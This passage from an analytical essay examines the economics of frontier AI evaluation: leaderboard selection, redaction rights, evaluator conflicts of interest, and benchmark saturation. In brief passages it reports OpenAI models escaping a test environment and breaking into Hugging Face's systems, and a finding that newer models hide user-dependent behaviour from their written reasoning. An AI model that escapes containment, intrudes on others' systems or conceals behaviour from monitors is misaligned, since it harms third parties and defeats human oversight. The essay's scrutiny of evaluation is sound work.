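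*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. The paper identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on the site's image leaderboard, for a total of 43. The paper found none from academic laboratories.

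Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and their measured scores differ only by chance, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average score is then accurate, but the highest of the 27 will on average be about 2σ above it. With two versions the expected gap is 0.56σ, and with ten it is 1.54σ.

Singh and colleagues estimated the role of chance by entering two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is a 95% margin, the standard error is a little over 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high. An error that large matters because leaderboard scores are close together. Four other models ranked between the two copies.

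Companies normally test versions that really differ. Singh and colleagues also entered two variants of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models scored between them. Part of that gap may be a real difference in quality, and it is sensible to release the better variant. But if chance accounts for half the variance in scores, then on average half of the winner's lead is luck and would disappear in a new test. Readers could correct for this, and tell a very good model from a lucky one, only if they knew how many versions the company had tried.

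Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and entered four private versions of its own for the study. Their experiment with identical copies is persuasive anyway, because it does not depend on who ran it. They want the site to publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a company can test at once. (Private testing also gives companies user prompts to train on, which is a separate problem.)

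Developers can be selective about evaluators as well as scores. Charnock and colleagues warn that if reviews happen only at a developer's discretion, the developer may be more willing to commission one when it expects a good result.

### Who can block a report

Evaluators who have no agreement with the developer can publish what they like, although some companies' terms of service discourage the testing itself. Under a contract, the developer usually has some say over what is published. *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, records cases in which evaluators could publish independently after the company reviewed and possibly redacted their work, and others in which the company wrote its own summary of their main findings.

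In summer 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. Their public report was detailed, but according to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from it, except for an agreed description of the scope and terms. METR's joint report on four developers also left out some context without marking each omission.

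Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings altogether, leaving only the purpose and dates of the review public. They say such a clause might persuade more developers to take part, but they recommend against letting developers block findings.

Developers may not need this concession, judging by the earlier calculation. Blocking an adverse finding would save the developer there only $1 million on average, too little to close the $3 million gap between its costs and its gain. For an embedded review that causes no delay, an exit clause would change the developer's decision only if an adverse finding cost it more than $80 million. These numbers are invented, though, and a company facing lawsuits might well expect to lose that much.

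Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, with limits on redaction similar to those in Anthropic's October terms for METR. The developer would then publish how it plans to act on the recommendations, or explain why it rejected them.

### Whether developers act on published findings

A published finding can still do good if it leads the developer to fix the problem. Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for evidence of this in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

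The researchers classified 211 of the findings as adverse. Each rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described what might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the researchers' predefined criteria for significant risk.

They then searched for a public response from the company to each of the 179 findings. A response counted if it was specific and in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and if the company explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the findings, or 86%. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

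Developers may fix a flaw without announcing it, or announce the fix without mentioning the evaluator. The study would count either as no response, so it does not show that 154 risks remain. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic did act quickly on some serious findings when METR attacked its monitoring systems. If developers had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, they would have addressed 57% of the total instead of 14%. The study also leaves out findings that evaluators never published, which may have received better or worse responses.

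Quiet fixes protect users but do little for a developer's reputation, because outsiders cannot tell that anything has changed. A developer that wants credit for responding to evaluators has to publicly document what it changed and why.

### Scoring companies in public

Few customers will read hundreds of evaluation reports, so some organisations condense the evidence into public scorecards. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including outside testing before release, whistleblower protection and plans for controlling very advanced AI. Seven experts reviewed public evidence and companies' answers to a survey, and the institute averaged their grades.

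| Company | Grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. This is partly by design, because answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Companies with better practices may also be more willing to describe them. But the advantage cannot be large in every case, because Z.ai finished only a hundredth of a point ahead of Alibaba Cloud.

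Other scorecards grade only what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' written safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

Anyone who writes a scorecard has to decide how to rate a company that withholds information. Buck, who works at Redwood Research, describes the dilemma in a post on the forum LessWrong. If assessors use their best guess, a company with unusually poor practices benefits from hiding them. If they assume the worst, companies have a reason to be open, but the scores may be wrong and are easier to dismiss. For example, the scorecard AI Lab Watch gave Google a low security rating because the company had disclosed little about its security, and some people at Google DeepMind then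 found the scorecard less credible.

Suppose a company that keeps its security practices secret deserves 70 out of 100 for security, and a typical company deserves 50. Giving the secretive company 0 would be 70 points too low, and its own engineers would know it. A score of 50 would be closer, but would also reward a silent company that deserved 20. Unravelling suggests a score between 0 and 50, because companies with bad security have more reason to stay silent than those with good security. The right score depends on how many companies have other reasons for secrecy, which assessors do not know. They could avoid some of this problem by publishing one score for openness and another for their best estimate of security, with a range around that estimate. The *AI Safety Index* partly does this by grading information sharing separately, though that grade also counts towards the overall score.

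Buck points out that making companies easier to compare puts more pressure on them to behave well but makes them less willing to share private information. He thinks METR deliberately made it very hard to compare the four developers in its joint report.

It is not clear that scorecards have changed what companies do. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development if they approached certain danger levels, yet Anthropic still came first in the rankings. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, but legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union were approaching and may have influenced Meta more than its grade did.

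### Whether customers or investors punish poor results

Reputation affects a developer's decisions only if someone acts on it. The Belfer study tracked companies and policymakers, and the *AI Safety Index* grades companies' practices, so neither shows whether a poor result costs a developer money. A direct test would compare sales or share prices before and after an adverse finding. Share prices would help little for the years the Belfer study covers, because OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded, and the effect of a finding about one model would be hard to detect in the share price of a company as large as Google or Meta.

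Incidents seem to put pressure on developers. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI let outside investigators work on site and extended their visit from two days to six. Its chief executive later promised evaluators access similar to an employee's. But this pressure followed an attack on another company, and an evaluator who finds the same weakness before it causes harm may attract much less attention.

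Large customers do not always want more caution. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

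## What happens when the evaluated company chooses and pays the evaluator

A good result is reassuring only if the evaluator would also have reported a bad one. Customers have reason to doubt this under the company-pays model, in which the evaluated company chooses and pays its evaluator. Financial auditors usually work this way, and so do some AI evaluators. According to Brundage and colleagues, organisations that assess AI are generally funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from frontier developers. Even an evaluator that refuses those payments can need a developer's goodwill.

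### Four kinds of dependence

The most obvious conflict of interest is the evaluator's dependence on fees. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, on the grounds that AI evaluation should grow into an industry like any other. It refuses pay that depends on the outcome, takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company. These rules guard against payments that resemble bribes, but Apollo may still hope the company will hire it again.

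Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, but it pays Accenture for its embedded evaluation. Accenture is so large that these payments are probably a small part of its income, but they could matter a great deal to Faculty, the unit that does the testing.

Evaluators also depend on developers for access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can put implicit pressure on evaluators to avoid findings that might put that access at risk. The pressure may be as strong on a non-profit as on a company, since donors have less reason to support an evaluator that has lost access.

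Future employment is another source of pressure. Developers and evaluators need people with the same skills, so staff move between them in both directions. An employee who hopes to join a developer may not want to annoy it, and one who has just left may still have friends or shares there. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, gives the example of a researcher who consulted for OpenAI, contributed to the system card for its GPT-4o model, and later co-wrote an evaluation of GPT-4o for Transluce. (A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model and the tests it ran.)

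Evaluators and developers can have funders, friends or family in common. These ties are the hardest to regulate, because nobody signs a contract and the people involved may believe the tie has no effect on them.

### What an adverse report costs the evaluator

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator earns $2 million a year from one developer. If it values each year's income at 0.9 times the previous year's, all its future fees are worth $18 million today. The evaluator has found a serious flaw and must decide how bluntly to report it. An adverse report would cut the chance that the developer renews the contract by 0.3, so the evaluator would lose an expected 0.3 × $18 million, or $5.4 million.

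A lenient report also has an expected cost. If there is a 5% chance that someone exposes the leniency, and exposure would cost the evaluator $20 million in lost business and lawsuits, the expected cost is $1 million. Leniency therefore leaves the evaluator $4.4 million better off than a strict report would. It remains the more profitable choice until the chance of exposure reaches 27%, when its expected cost equals the cost of a strict report.

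The chance of catching a lenient evaluator may well be low. Evaluation is a credence good, so a customer who reads a mild report usually can't tell whether the model was safe or the evaluator was lenient. Even after an accident, the evaluator can say that it tested carefully but missed the flaw.

Refusing fees reduces an evaluator's incentive to be lenient but does not remove it. If access to the developer's future models is worth $10 million to a non-profit, because of the donations and influence it brings, a 0.3 drop in the chance of keeping that access costs the non-profit $3 million on average. The non-profit then gains from leniency as long as the chance of exposure is below 0.15.

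An evaluator can be lenient in two ways, which affect the developer's calculation differently. It might tell the developer everything in private and soften only the public report. The developer can then still fix the flaw, and it avoids A, the cost of an adverse finding. Outsiders lose information, but the model gets safer. Or the evaluator might not look very hard, which lowers q, the chance of finding the flaw. This is worse for everyone outside the deal, and harder to detect.

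All of this can happen with honest staff. Testing AI involves many judgement calls, such as how long to keep trying to get past a safeguard or whether to include a strange result in the summary. An evaluator who makes each call slightly in the client's favour may never notice the pattern. The calculation leaves out professional pride and the wish to prevent harm, which presumably draw many people to this work.

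### Shopping for an evaluator

The pressure to be lenient grows if the developer can easily switch evaluators. If a more lenient competitor were available, an adverse report might cut the chance of renewal by 0.8 instead of 0.3. The report would then cost the evaluator an expected $14.4 million, and leniency would be profitable as long as the chance of exposure was below 0.72.

Shopping for a favourable evaluation can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each of three evaluators independently has a 50% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one of them misses it is 87.5%, so a developer that hires all three and publishes only the most favourable report will usually have one that doesn't mention the flaw. If the developer had to publish all three, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one report revealed it.

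Over time, shopping for favourable evaluators also changes who is in the market, because strict evaluators lose clients to lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors. For now, developers have little choice because there are so few qualified evaluators. More evaluators would ease the shortage of testing, but they would also make shopping easier unless someone other than the developer chose the evaluator.

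### Credit ratings and carbon offsets

Credit-rating agencies are the best-known example of this problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that bundled home loans into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. A bank that disliked one agency's assessment could try another agency. The agencies gave their top rating to many securities that later lost much of their value.

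*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares AI evaluators paid by developers to credit rating agencies paid by bond issuers. But these payments cannot fully explain the agencies' failure in the 2008 financial crisis. Issuers had been paying for their own ratings since the 1970s without a failure on that scale, and the agencies' models badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the United States at once. The fees may have mattered mainly because they gave the agencies little reason to question those models.

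Carbon offsets may be a closer comparison, because their auditors also have to judge something they cannot directly measure. A company that buys an offset might pay to protect a forest, for example, and count the saved carbon against its own emissions. The offset is worthless if nobody was going to cut down the trees. The auditor therefore has to decide whether the project's claim about what would have happened without it is believable, much as an AI evaluator has to decide whether a developer's argument that a model is safe is sound.

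In a 2025 paper in *Science*, the law professor Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles, a former adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency, studied 95 carbon offset projects that had serious problems even though a leading registry had certified them. The registry later rejected or suspended some, and peer-reviewed research found that others had greatly exaggerated their emissions savings. Just over 30 auditors were accredited to assess such projects, and 21 of them had worked on at least one of the 95, according to Energy Connects' *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets*.

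With about two-thirds of the auditors involved, it is hard to blame a few bad firms. Coglianese and Giles blame economic incentives and an unconscious bias towards the client, and doubt that auditors could make a living if they rejected as many projects as they should. But the figures do not give an error rate, because the researchers started from projects already known to be bad. A busy auditor could easily appear in such a sample after a single mistake. Nor do the figures separate the wish to please a client from the difficulty of the task, which would require a comparison with auditors whom someone else chose and paid. (Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat ran an experiment of that kind with pollution auditors.)

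Coglianese and Giles also expect that growing demand for offsets would make the problem worse. If the same is true of AI, a law that required every developer to buy an audit but let it choose the auditor could produce many more audits without much more scrutiny.

### Who pays for AI evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traces every evaluation mentioned in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and, where possible, to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Other organisations ran the remaining 166 or so, roughly two per system card. The same few outside evaluators appear repeatedly, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate.

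Funding for third-party AI evaluation comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance alone would produce. These findings cover only what evaluators and funders disclose. Counting evaluations also doesn't measure their depth, since a quick benchmark and a month-long investigation each count as one.

Concentrated funding can make evaluation less reliable even if no funder ever interferes. In the shopping example, three independent evaluators had a 12.5% chance of all missing the flaw. If they had learned the same methods and worried about the same risks because one funder had chosen all three, they might all find it or all miss it. The chance that everyone missed it would then be 50%, the same as with a single evaluator.

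Shared funders could also push evaluators towards alarm instead of leniency. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's o1 model, Leicht notes that many prominent evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for evaluations. Opponents can say that these groups are lobbying for their sister organisations' income. Leicht adds that frightening results get the most media attention, and that developers also benefit from them because a dangerous model sounds powerful.

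Leicht would prefer for-profit evaluators with less attachment to a cause, working for governments or civil society groups that have no stake in the evaluation industry. He admits that commercial evaluators also create problems. Dan Hendrycks, a leading figure in AI safety in California, helped draft the state's AI bill SB 1047 and was also involved in Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. The conflict of interest was eventually resolved, but Leicht thinks it reduced political support for the bill.

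### A simulated evaluator that sells its services

Dave and colleagues simulated the AI industry with a different payment model, since no one can rerun the real industry. Their simulated market has six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. It runs for 40 rounds, each representing about a month. Developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product, and customers choose between developers based partly on published scores.

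In the normal version of the market, the evaluator is not a business, but in the other version it charges developers for each model they submit. Developers can submit up to ten models per round and keep the best score. Those that pay also get early information about how new benchmarks will be scored, and some have extra money from a parent company to spend on submissions.

Dave and colleagues ran this comparison both with fixed rules determining every decision and with large language models deciding for the developers, the regulator and the funders. They measured market concentration as the sum of the squares of the developers' market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly and about 0.17 for six companies with equal shares.

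The two methods gave opposite results. The commercial evaluator raised concentration by an average of 0.041 over 30 runs with fixed rules, but lowered it by an average of 0.029 over two runs in which language models made the decisions. Neither result is reliable. If the payment model made no difference, chance would still produce an effect as large as the first about one time in five, and two runs are too few to establish the second.

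Some other effects appeared in both language-model runs. The gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction widened slightly, by 0.011 in one run and 0.008 in the other. One developer, Apex, gained about eight percentage points of market share on average while cutting the share of its budget spent on safety by about two points. Dave and colleagues think Apex gained because it was well placed to use the extra submissions, not because its models were safer.

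The simulation is more relevant to shopping than to leniency. Its evaluator never has to decide whether to soften a finding, and scores rise because developers can pay for more attempts and better information. Dave and colleagues made the advantage from early information large enough to stand out from random variation, and removed the usual delay before developers see their scores on private tests. They treat the results as ideas to test in real markets. The most useful idea may be that selling evaluations could distort scores even if no evaluator acts dishonestly.

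### Why an evaluator might stay honest

An evaluator that wants to stay in business has reason to protect its reputation. If the evaluator in the earlier example had ten clients like the first, its future fees would be worth $180 million, and it might lose all of them if it were caught being dishonest. A 0.05 chance of that would cost it $9 million on average, more than the $5.4 million it would lose by upsetting one client, so it would be better off financially being honest.

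Reputation can keep a paid evaluator honest only if clients want an evaluator that others trust, and if there are enough clients that no single one matters too much. Frontier AI has only a handful of possible clients, and METR's single-company evaluations in 2026 covered just two. Even with many clients, a valuable reputation is not always enough. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had many clients and still approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, whose collapse destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions. Tech Policy Press concludes from this case that financial dependence undermines oversight. Andersen broke up after the scandal, so the firm had a strong reason not to approve the accounts. One possible explanation for why it did is that the partners who handled Enron had more to lose from offending that client than the firm as a whole did.

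Some evaluators, such as METR, refuse money from developers. METR's supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Having many donors gives each one less power over METR, but the companies it studies could stop letting it use their models for free. There may also not be enough donations to fund every evaluator this way. Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for the field to grow on.

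The most practical objection to strict rules is that they would exclude too many of the people who can do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that the specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. They still recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models.

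This is a good reason to let former developer staff become evaluators, but a much weaker reason to let someone evaluate a company while discussing a job there, because a colleague could usually take over that evaluation.

### The dispute over METR

These arguments became personal in September 2026, after METR and Redwood Research investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Two of the three investigators came from METR, according to Platformer.

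Curi reported that one of the lead investigators was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. If so, the investigator was not examining a company their spouse helped to govern, but this does not show whether Christiano and OpenAI were already discussing the appointment during the investigation. Curi also reported that an Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR.

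Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR was too close to Anthropic, was too small, and had no authority that Anthropic could not take away. Much of the evidence came from METR's own disclosures that some of its staff had strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shared a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges praised METR for its candour but thought it would fail the standard for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audited.

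Bak-Coleman later added a case from METR's own disclosures, in which an evaluator worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic while in talks with the company about a job. He also applied a test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He asks readers to imagine the same network of donors, staff and companies in the oil or tobacco industry. METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest.

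METR's record offers some evidence that it doesn't simply protect its access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report about AI speeding up AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of answering them accurately. Four months later, Anthropic published its plan for embedded evaluators, named METR as an example, and gave it more access than before.

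So METR kept its access after at least one critical review. This is only one case, though, and it concerned the quality of an argument. A finding that forced Anthropic to delay a major release would be a harder test. The ties that critics describe show that METR has conflicts of interest, but not that it softened a finding because of them. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it did, because they have not seen the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's reports. An evaluator in that position needs to look independent as well as be independent, because readers have little to judge it by except its reputation.

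### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On September 18, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators, with more than 100 signatories. They include Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, and the heads of several organisations that sell or carry out evaluations and might benefit from the proposal. The table compares the letter's conditions with the four kinds of dependence.

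| Dependence | What the signatories want | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | No payment that depends on findings, no other significant business with the developer, and funding that survives an unflattering report | Who would provide that funding |
| Access | Protection from retaliation, and access like that of highly privileged employees | Whether a developer may quietly decide not to invite an evaluator back |
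| Future employment | Evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and reduce them | Which past or future jobs count |
| Funders and social ties | The same disclosure, and several evaluators with different views | Whether evaluators may share the same few donors |

The signatories also want evaluators to keep full editorial control and be able to speak directly to a developer's board. Developers could remove material only temporarily, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

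The ban on payment that depends on findings matters less than it sounds. The evaluator in the worked example received the same $2 million whatever it reported, and only the prospect of renewal tempted it to be lenient. Secure funding would do more. If it meant that an adverse report lowered the probability of renewal by 0.05 instead of 0.3, the report would cost the evaluator $0.9 million, slightly less than the $1 million it could expect to lose by being lenient.

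The Forum has a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use. Bak-Coleman argues that it has large gaps. One question on the AEF-1 checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. METR could therefore answer no in November, despite the job talks. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

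AEF-1 also bars the developer under evaluation from financially controlling the evaluator, but it does not expressly bar the developer's competitors from doing so. In November, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the arrangement on that ground alone. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. For comparison, members of American heart-disease guideline panels who have ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the relevant recommendations.

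The Forum could close several of these gaps by also asking about recent jobs, job offers, relatives and donors' investments. Dependence on future access is harder to fix through disclosure, because readers already know that the evaluator wants to be given access again. That pressure will remain as long as the developer decides which evaluators get access.

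## Why too little is invested in better evaluation methods

Even a fully independent evaluator needs a test that works, and for some risks nobody has one. Transluce found that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Older models sometimes revealed this in their written reasoning, but newer models no longer do, so the change in behavior is harder to detect. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko.

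A better method raises q, the chance that a test finds a flaw. In the developer's calculation, an increase from 0.5 to 0.6 would avert another $10 million of harm per model on average. But the developer would have borne only a tenth of that harm and would face more adverse findings, so it would gain $0.8 million. If the method cost $3 million to invent, the developer would not fund it to test only one model.

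### A test that anyone can copy

An evaluation method becomes a public good once its inventor publishes it. Suppose a new test costs $3 million to develop and is worth $1 million to each of ten users, such as developers, insurers and government institutes. Its total value is $10 million, but no user will fund it alone. If all ten shared the cost, each would pay $0.3 million and gain $0.7 million. A user who refused to pay would gain even more, because the other nine would still benefit from funding the test and could not stop anyone from using it. If enough users wait for the others to pay, nobody develops the test.

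The inventor could try to sell the test, but buyers can copy it. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) model the same problem for benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. A company that builds a benchmark captures only part of the value it creates, so it invests less than would be best for society. In the example, the inventor must capture at least 30% of the $10 million to break even.

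### How benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is most informative when its questions are about as hard as the best AI models can manage. If every leading model answers the same 90 of 100 questions correctly, only the other ten can show which is better. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a question also becomes less informative if developers have trained on it or something similar. As a benchmark loses validity in these ways, its scores get noisier, and the variance of their random error quadruples if validity halves.

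This can happen quickly. Esposito and Zhang note that models surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, within 18 months of its introduction. By August 2026, the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests of knowledge and mathematics, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). Indian models get their best results on those two tests, so buyers have less information for comparing them with the leading models.

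In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how well 60 benchmarks still separate the top five models. They divided the gap between the first and fifth scores by its standard error and calculated a saturation index, exp(−r²), from the result, r. The index is 1 if the scores are identical, 0.78 if the gap is half a standard error and 0.37 if it is a full one. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the benchmarks. About 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant.

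The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues adjusted for benchmark size. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they treated one with 10,000 questions as if it had only 100, which makes its scores look harder to tell apart. When they used the real number of questions, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order, but 82% moved to a different band on the index, usually a neighbouring one.

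Saturation can be a good sign when it means that models have mastered a useful task. But saturation of a test for dangerous abilities removes a source of reassurance. A model that fails a good test of whether it can help make a weapon probably cannot help much. Once models pass, evaluators need a harder test to find out how much they can help.

A short useful life raises the yearly cost of a test. Suppose the $3 million test lasts three years and its value to users is spread evenly over that time. The test then costs $1 million a year and is worth about $3.3 million a year to the ten users together. If it lasts only one year, it costs $3 million a year and the users barely gain. If it lasts nine months, it costs $4 million a year, which is more than its combined value to them.

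Replacements may also get more expensive. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises ever more steeply with its difficulty, because few experts can write questions that the best models cannot answer. In data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a platform for expert labour, they found that such experts command higher pay. Software could lower costs, however. In August, the evaluation company Vals AI released a tool that can turn any GitHub repository into a custom coding benchmark, as Krishnan (2026) announced in *Series A*.

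### A game between evaluator and developer

Developers can also train for a test they know is coming, even without seeing the exact questions. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game. The evaluator wants a model that does well on every task that matters to society, weighted by importance, while the developer wants a high score. Each side knows of some tasks that the other does not, and some important tasks are unknown to both.

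The evaluator first announces how it will choose and score tasks. The developer then trains its model, and the evaluator runs the test. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer trains for that list. Truong and colleagues prove that when the evaluator does not know every important task, no fixed list can guarantee the best result for society.

Suppose the evaluator keeps its list of tasks secret and draws one at random. The developer then aims for the best average result across all the tasks it thinks might come up. For example, if ten abilities matter equally and the evaluator can test only four, a developer that knew which four would train for those, while one that thought any of the ten might come up would train for all of them, including the six that the evaluator cannot test.

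This works only if the developer's beliefs are close to what matters to society. Truong and colleagues show that society's loss is at most 4·B·d, where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task. The distance d is 0 if the developer's beliefs match the tasks' true importance and 1 if they do not overlap. If scores run from 0 to 1 and d is 0.05, the loss is at most 0.2. A developer that correctly guesses what the evaluator cannot test has no reason to train for it, no matter how randomly the tasks are drawn.

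A score based on one task is also very noisy. Testing k tasks cuts the variance by roughly a factor of k, but it shows the developer k tasks in every round. The developer gradually learns what the evaluator tends to test and trains for that. After t rounds, the upper limit on society's loss is proportional to kt/(kt + N), where N is the number of tasks that matter. If 400 tasks matter and the evaluator tests four per round, this fraction is 9% after ten rounds and 50% after 100. With 32 tasks per round, it is 44% after ten rounds.

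New tasks can repair the damage. In the model, the evaluator looks for gaps in its coverage, for example through complaints about failures that its tests missed, and shifts a share ρ of its testing towards them each round. This makes the developer's knowledge from earlier rounds go out of date, so the fraction levels off at k/(ρN + k). With four draws and a ρ of 0.1, it stays at 9% instead of rising towards 100%. An evaluator that finds gaps faster can reveal more. If N is 400 and the standard deviation of task scores is 0.5, the formula gives three draws per round when ρ is 0.1 and five when it is 0.2.

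Truong and colleagues tested this in a partly synthetic experiment. They statistically identified eight underlying skills from the answers of 48 AI systems to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They then simulated an evaluator and a developer with a pool of 400 tasks. The evaluator knew of only 90 tasks, which drew on four of the skills, and the developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight skills.

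When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer's model fell well short of the best result for society, no matter how many tasks it included. When the evaluator drew tasks at random, a developer that knew of all eight skills and had enough tasks to practise on came close to the best result. Over 200 rounds without new tasks, society's loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator drew more tasks. When the evaluator corrected its coverage by 10% or 20% a round, the loss peaked and then shrank.

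The experiment confirms that the mathematics works with a realistic mix of skills. But both players followed the model's rules, so it does not show how a real developer would respond. Truong and colleagues say the worst strategy, publishing every task and rarely adding new ones, is the default for many benchmarks. Better strategies need a steady supply of new tasks, which costs money. HELM, Stanford's public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

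### Public, private and mixed benchmarks

Publishing a benchmark's questions lets outsiders check results, but it also lets developers train models on those questions. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the old answers. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite this case and propose a compromise in which evaluators keep the questions and answers secret but publish what the benchmark should measure and the evidence that it does so.

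| Test | Questions | Design | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | Mostly public | Public | Developers can train on the questions |
| SEAL, from the data company Scale AI | Private | Partly public | Outsiders cannot reproduce the results, and Scale AI also sells training data |
| Face recognition tests by the US standards agency NIST | Private | Mostly public | Outsiders see little of the specific tasks |
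| Chatbot Arena | Supplied by users as they vote | Mostly public | Developers can tailor models to the known scoring system |
| SAT, the American college entrance exam | Private | Public | The College Board has to keep questions from leaking |

The SAT comes closest to a compromise between secrecy and openness. Its owner, the College Board, keeps current questions secret but publishes studies of how well scores predict college grades. Secrecy is harder in AI because an evaluator that tests a model through the developer's own service has to send the developer every question, and the developer could save them. Supporters of fully public tests argue that any hidden part favours insiders, and that evaluators should deal with leaks by constantly adding new questions.

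There is little evidence on whether private tests last longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 they studied were private.

A private test can also measure the wrong thing without anyone noticing. Dave and colleagues used their simulated market to compare the gap between a model's score and its users' satisfaction under public and private benchmarks. When language models made the main decisions, keeping the benchmark private narrowed the gap in 10 of 13 cases and widened it in three. One of the three tested clinical reasoning. Its private version gave more weight to general reasoning, where developers were strong, and less to medical knowledge, so scores rose without the models becoming more useful to doctors. Dave and colleagues built such differences in weighting into the simulation, so the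 result shows that this can happen but not how often. Publishing a test's design would help outsiders spot the problem.

### Few customers and weak bargaining power

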